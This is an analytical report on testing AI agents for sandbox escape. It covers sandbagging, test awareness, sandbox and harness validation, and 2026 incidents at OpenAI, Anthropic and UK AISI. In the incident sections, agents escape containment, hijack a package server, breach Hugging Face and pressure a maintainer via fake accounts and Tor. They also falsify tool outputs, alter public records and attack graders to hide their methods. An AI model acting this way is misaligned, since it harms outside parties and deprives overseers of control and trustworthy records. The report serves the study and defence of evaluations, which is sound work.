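GPT-5 failed all 25 of its runs on the five tasks rated 4 or 5, with five runs per task. The 13% limit assumes that the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, but Mythos Preview's success rates on these tasks ranged from 20% to 100%. GPT-5 might have had a 40% chance on one task and none on the other four. Its average success rate would then be 8%, which is below the limit, and it would still fail all 25 runs about 8% of the time.

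The pooled figure is a reasonable upper limit on GPT-5's average success rate over those five tasks, but the upper limit for any single task is still 43%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend analysing different sub-tasks separately for this reason. An attacker needs only one weakness that works, so the average may matter less than the rates on individual tasks.

Low success rates also matter more than they seem to, because an agent can try again. An agent that succeeds in 20% of runs has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent runs.

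| True success rate per run | Chance of no success in five runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 43% | 6% | 94% |

If a model succeeds at a task one time in five, an evaluator who runs the task five times has a one in three chance of seeing only failures. An attacker with the same model would probably escape within five attempts, and Marchand and colleagues found that many runs cost only about a dollar. The calculation assumes that each attempt starts afresh and that nobody intervenes after the first failure.

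Mythos Preview's best-known result is that it solved all 18 tasks at least once, but it solved one of the difficulty 4 tasks in only one of five runs. If its true success rate on that task was 20%, it had a one in three chance of failing all five runs and finishing with 17 of 18.

Testing each task only once makes this worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. With 18 tasks, a single lucky or unlucky run moves the score by 5.6 points.

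### Agents that could do better but don't

More runs don't help if the agent is failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring, or because someone trained it to look harmless.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to identify which ones. The second team caught one of the two when it wasn't allowed to train the models and both when it was, but each time it also wrongly accused all three honest models.

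The auditors were better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the test restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Another team had also trained these models to sandbag, and models that do so without being deliberately trained to may be harder to correct.

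To underperform only when tested, a model would have to recognise tests, and current models are fairly good at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and within each closed-source model family, the newest scored highest. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on it.

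It is also hard to predict how recognising a test will change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which making models more or less aware of being tested changed their behaviour on safety-related tasks, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

The SandboxEscapeBench prompt tells the agent that it is playing an escape game, so the agent doesn't have to detect that it is being tested. This could make an agent bolder, because the prompt gives it permission to escape, or more cautious, because the prompt implies that somebody will read the result. An evaluator could disguise the test, but it would then measure something closer to propensity than to capability.

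Transcripts also may not show whether the capability is missing. Marchand and colleagues found runs in which an agent made its own task impossible, for example by deleting a file it needed. Most of these runs were by smaller and open-source models that made many other mistakes, so the most likely explanation is clumsiness. But a capable model that was failing deliberately could do the same thing and leave a similar transcript.

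Training on a correct example worked best for Taylor and colleagues, but it is awkward to use in escape evaluations. Outside evaluators often can't train the model they are testing. Those who can would have to train it on a successful escape, which might teach it the skill they are trying to measure.

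## Checking the boundary, keeping evidence and repeating the test

A captured flag or a failed attempt is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows what state the sandbox was in during the run. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic concluded that it would have found the open connection sooner if it had validated every internet path beforehand and monitored the logs as they came in. There is little published advice on how to validate those paths. In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often study whether models write malicious code but rarely discuss how to test the machines that run it.

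### Trying the ways out first

SandboxEval is a set of 51 small programs that attempt things malicious code might do on a Linux system. The evaluator runs them where model-written code will run and notes which ones succeed.

| What the programs attempt | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the system and its files | 19 | Listing users, running processes and environment variables |
| Changing files and permissions | 17 | Writing to protected files, taking ownership of them |
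| Communicating with the outside | 8 | Opening a website, sending email, using cloud storage |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Gaining administrator rights, filling the disk, shutting the system down |

A program that succeeds hasn't necessarily found a fault. Most sandboxes reveal their time zone, for instance, and many tasks require writing files. The evaluator has to compare the results with a specification she has already written.

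Rabin and colleagues tried the tests on an installation of Dyff, an open-source framework for assessing AI models. The results mostly confirmed that the sandbox was configured as intended. They also showed that the container could read environment variables that needed investigating, which led to a review of the configuration. Environment variables are settings that a program inherits from whatever started it, and they sometimes include passwords.

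The eight communication tests are relevant to Anderson's requirement that the reference monitor always be invoked. Each test attempts a connection over a route that a closed sandbox should block. If the connection succeeds, either no check covers the route or a rule allows it.

These tests would have given mixed results on the sandboxes in the 2026 incidents. In Irregular's exercises, the internet connection was live, so opening any public website would have revealed it. Frontier Security's sandbox blocked most websites but allowed access to GitHub, so the result would have depended on which site the evaluator tried. OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed, because it blocked direct connections and the agents got out through the package service, Artifactory.

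A few failed attempts to reach outside addresses are weak evidence that a boundary holds. According to OpenAI's records, it brought a rebuilt Artifactory online early on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that afternoon. About 35 hours later, an agent reached a public website. An evaluator who had used the same three requests as a pre-run check would have approved the service.

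A pass therefore shows only that the routes the evaluator tried were closed when she tried them. She can find more routes to test by checking what each service inside the boundary can reach. OpenAI now bars its riskiest workloads from reaching the internet through other services as well as directly.

### Testing the harness

The harness runs outside the sandbox but processes text that the agent writes, so it has to meet the tamperproof requirement. When UK AISI released its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, it acknowledged that agents might one day use this text to attack Inspect's own code, and said it was considering defences.

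Similar flaws have already turned up in coding tools, which also run a model's commands. Rashidi confirmed two in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both have since been fixed. After a user opened an unfamiliar project, but before they decided whether to trust it, one flaw let the project's code run and the other could expose the user's access keys.

Agents have also tried to tamper with the software that grades them. OpenAI found that models in its July incident sometimes attacked the evaluator's container to hide how they had obtained an answer.

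SandboxEval covers only part of this problem by testing what code can do to the machine that runs it. This matters because many harnesses run model-written code again during scoring, sometimes with less protection than during the task. SandboxEval doesn't test whether an agent's text could take over the program that reads it. Even a harness that withstands every known attack may have an undiscovered flaw.

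### Matching the isolation to the task

UK AISI's toolkit gives evaluators three kinds of sandbox: Docker for running a few containers together, Kubernetes for larger simulated systems, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. An accompanying protocol helps evaluators set the limits on tools, host and network separately. UK AISI expects the person responsible for an evaluation and its technical lead to make these decisions case by case.

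A reference monitor must be small enough to analyse, and tailoring the sandbox to the task helps meet that requirement. The evaluator has to examine every service and permission the agent can use, so removing the ones the task doesn't need reduces the chance of a mistake. For example, if a task needs no extra software, the evaluator can leave out the package server and doesn't have to check what that server can reach.

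But choosing a suitable sandbox depends on a prediction of what the agent will do, which goes out of date. UK AISI published the toolkit in August 2025. In July 2026, agents in one of its own tests used the open internet to target real people. UK AISI says it had judged this level of access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires somebody to justify internet access each time.

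### Testing again after a change

A sandbox that passed its checks last month may have a new open path today. OpenAI writes that gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Retesting helps check whether the sandbox still meets the always-invoked requirement after such changes.

OpenAI's repair of Artifactory in early July closed the route to administrator rights but left agents able to start a new message board. A test of the old route would have passed, so finding the new message board required testing again whether separate runs could communicate.

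OpenAI is building tools that will let its own models regularly attack its research environments to check whether the important restrictions still hold. These attacks should find more weaknesses than a fixed list of tests can, and they should improve as the models do. But they share a weakness that Anderson saw in human "tiger teams": a failed attack may reflect the attacker's limits more than the boundary's strength. A lab that tests its sandbox with an older model therefore learns little about what a newer one will find.

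The task itself also needs retesting. After the misconfigured prompts in its July runs, UK AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

### How the incidents came to light

No set of checks finds every gap, so an evaluator also needs a way to detect when an agent crosses the boundary. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI discovered their incidents in quite different ways.

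| Organisation | When the harmful activity took place | What led to its discovery | When the organisation recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 to 13 July for the intrusion into Hugging Face | An alert about its own systems, followed by a comparison with Hugging Face's findings | 20 July |
| Anthropic | From January 2026 | A search of old transcripts | 24 July for three incidents, August for a fourth |
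| UK AISI | 25 to 28 July | An alert from general security monitoring | 28 July |

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

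A second alert followed on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made Artifactory unavailable. This time responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline and repaired it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the message board existed or why it mattered.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Only after a third alert, on 19 July, did OpenAI start the investigation that connected the intrusion to the agents. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion.

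The third alert was partly luck, because it came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, since it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

OpenAI's monitoring had therefore detected signs of trouble two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The people who saw the signs let the run continue, so more monitoring alone would not have fixed the problem. Under OpenAI's new rules, severe alerts reach staff at any hour, and teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which may be true, but the June alert came even earlier.

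Anthropic had no alert. It started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic says it stopped its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next, the oldest from April. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search missed the fourth case because the company had relied on an AI agent to save time. Staff came across the missing runs in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review. Anthropic then ran a wider search, in which it scanned for traces of internet use, such as public web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.

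The wider search is more convincing than the first because it began with traces in the transcripts and covered far more kinds of run. Its second stage still depends on a model's judgement. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful but small test of its sensitivity.

UK AISI responded fastest. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI says the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, the out-of-scope activity had been going on for up to three days. The alert also depended on the agent using Tor, which it did to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. An agent that pressured the same maintainer over an ordinary connection might have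 gone unnoticed for longer.

The incidents prompted others to check their own tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a fuller account (METR, 2026). A clean initial scan is weak evidence that nothing happened, given what Anthropic's first search missed.

### Records the agent cannot change

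Anthropic could investigate incidents that were months old because it had kept the transcripts. Such records are only useful if the agent couldn't alter them. When people on GitHub questioned code that UK AISI's agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier activity there to make it look harmless, so investigators who had only the public page would have seen the edited version.

A successful escape makes evidence harder to protect, because the agent may now control the machine that stores it. In SandboxEscapeBench, an agent that gets out of its container is in the virtual machine and might be able to change any log stored there. The harness keeps its record outside the virtual machine, so that record survives unless the agent crosses a second boundary. A log of the escape has to be somewhere the agent could not plausibly reach, even after crossing the boundary under test.

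Greenblatt and two METR researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident and found that over 7% contained false tool outputs that agents had deliberately produced.

An intact log can still be wrong, because the harness records whatever the sandbox returns. An agent that controls the part of the sandbox that produces its output can make the harness record false information. An evaluator needs to compare the log with a record from a component that the agent does not control, such as a network log kept elsewhere.

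OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to contradict Greenblatt's finding, but there are two possible explanations. OpenAI may mean that no agent altered a log after the harness had stored it, and Greenblatt found no successful case of that either. Or the graders and monitors may use a different record from the one the reviewers received. OpenAI's report doesn't make clear which explanation is right.

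All the false outputs that Greenblatt found were small and obvious tests, so they probably don't change the overall account of the incident, but he and his colleagues could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out that agents had changed or deleted messages on the message board, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster that ran it. They thought this unlikely, but there would have been no doubt if a system outside the agents' reach had copied the messages as they appeared.

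The agent's own reasoning is another record that investigators should treat with care. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that received only the model's actions would not have been exposed to this reasoning. Anthropic says its monitors that block actions as they happen catch such behaviour reliably.

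Research on the subject is sparse. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, one is mainly about keeping a verifiable record of what an agent executed, and one is mainly about controlling egress.

### What another evaluator needs to repeat a result

Anyone repeating an escape evaluation needs to know more than the model's name and score. SandboxEscapeBench is a good example of what to publish.

| Item | What Marchand and colleagues published | Why it matters |
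|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's name and, for Claude Mythos Preview, which checkpoint (saved version) they tested | Developers may test several versions under one name |
| Environment | Open code for the tasks and a virtual machine plugin, with kernel versions for some tasks | A newer version may lack the planted flaw |
| Prompt | The system prompt, the task prompt and the message that urges a stalled agent to continue | The wording affects what an agent attempts or refuses |
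| Tools | A shell and a way to submit answers, without a search tool | More tools may make escape easier |
| Budget | 2.5 million tokens per run at first, 100 million later, with five runs per task | A larger budget raises the success rate |
| Scoring | An exact match with the flag, with crashes counted as failures | A different rule for crashes changes the score |

Marchand and colleagues also report an agreement of 0.816 among the three experts on how hard the tasks are. This figure does not measure the reliability of the scoring, which requires no human judgement. Researchers could therefore reproduce every success rate and still dispute the claim that a model has reached difficulty 5.

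Repeating a test exactly also repeats any faults in its environment, so changing one component can reveal more. Marchand and colleagues built their tasks with Vagrant, a program for managing virtual machines, and also tested the benchmark on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. Two of the four shortcuts they found relied on Vagrant's default login details. If a model had escaped on Vagrant but failed the same task on Amazon's machines, that difference would have suggested that the escape relied on one of these two shortcuts.

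The evaluator should also save the prompt each agent received, because the template may differ from what the harness sent. UK AISI's investigators needed to know which runs had the misconfigured prompts before they could judge whether the faulty wording explained the agents' behaviour.

Some results can't be repeated. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of its incident. UK AISI's agents found accounts and messages that earlier agents had left on the public internet, and nobody can restore the internet to its state in late July. SandboxEscapeBench has a milder version of this problem because its agents can go online. If somebody posts a solution to one of its tasks, later models will take an easier test, even with the same code, prompt and budget.

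### Publishing tasks without spoiling them

Because the benchmark's tasks are public, Edera could try all 18 weaknesses against its own product, and readers can check whether a task tests what its label suggests. But developers may also train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and an agent may find the answers online.

As a compromise, UK AISI published tasks based on known types of weakness and kept a private test set for its own use, citing "security and evaluation integrity" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Breaking out*). Private tasks are harder to leak, but outsiders can't check them for shortcuts or broken set-ups. Readers have to trust that UK AISI reviews them as carefully as it reviewed the public tasks. Even with that review, UK AISI missed four shortcuts in the public tasks until models found them.

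The public set was a useful measure of the strongest models for only a short time. UK AISI announced it on 23 March 2026, and on 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which went on to solve every task at least once. Marchand and colleagues compare this with Cybench, an earlier set of hacking tasks where the best score took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%.

Leaked tasks are an unlikely explanation for such fast saturation. Developers normally finish most of a model's training well before they announce it, so Mythos Preview had little time to learn from the benchmark. It could have learned from public descriptions of the underlying weaknesses, one of which dates from 2014, but recognising documented weaknesses is part of the skill that the benchmark tests. Leakage will be harder to rule out for models trained from now on. Comparing their scores on the public and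 private tasks would help, since a model that had memorised the public tasks should do noticeably worse on the private ones.

An evaluator can still use a saturated benchmark to test smaller models, which fail many of the tasks, and to check a new harness. The benchmark can no longer show which of two very strong models is better at escaping, unless the evaluator compares how reliably they succeed.

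### Six days at OpenAI

An outside reviewer can look for mistakes that the evaluator would rather not find or has stopped noticing. In late July, OpenAI let Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, of METR, examine how its agents had behaved. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and received free use of its models but no other compensation.

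The repeat visits gave the reviewers many more transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out what this might miss, OpenAI gave them another 1,196, selected with a simple search for use of the message board. To check coverage, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random and looked in their collection for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although most of the transcripts had small gaps.

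OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The reviewers therefore did not cover the first message board in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Their agreement also excluded assessing how effective OpenAI's safeguards and investigation were. The review does not corroborate OpenAI's account of the June and July alerts or of its decision to let the run continue.

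The reviewers, Greenblatt and his colleagues, could not query the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. They could only read what the model had written at the time. Restricting access was a reasonable precaution after what the model had done, but it limited what anyone could learn. By contrast, Anthropic could replay the Mythos 5 run, which helped it correct its first account.

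Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers could not read everything themselves. They delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The reviewers noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. They checked what they could by hand and say they are less confident in their findings than they would be for a simpler incident.

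OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. The reviewers say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. They also say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

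Despite these limits, the review added information that OpenAI's own report lacks, including the share of transcripts with false outputs. It is good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week, but not of how well OpenAI contained them.

### Reviews of the other incidents

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for a METR investigation of its four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's staff. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and either side can propose an extension. UK AISI also said it intended to have METR review its incident, but it was still working out the scope when it published its account.

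The organisations involved have continued to study the UK AISI case. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If the models behave well because they recognise the test, a good result when it is repeated would be little evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

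METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses an Anthropic document about the risks from the company's models. It is separate from the investigation of these incidents, though the two are easy to confuse. The reviewers worked from that document alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions.

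They also note that they began before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that the new arrangement gives METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's employees when they carry out safety reviews. Reviewers with this access could look for relevant runs themselves, whereas Greenblatt and his colleagues had to rely on the company to select them.
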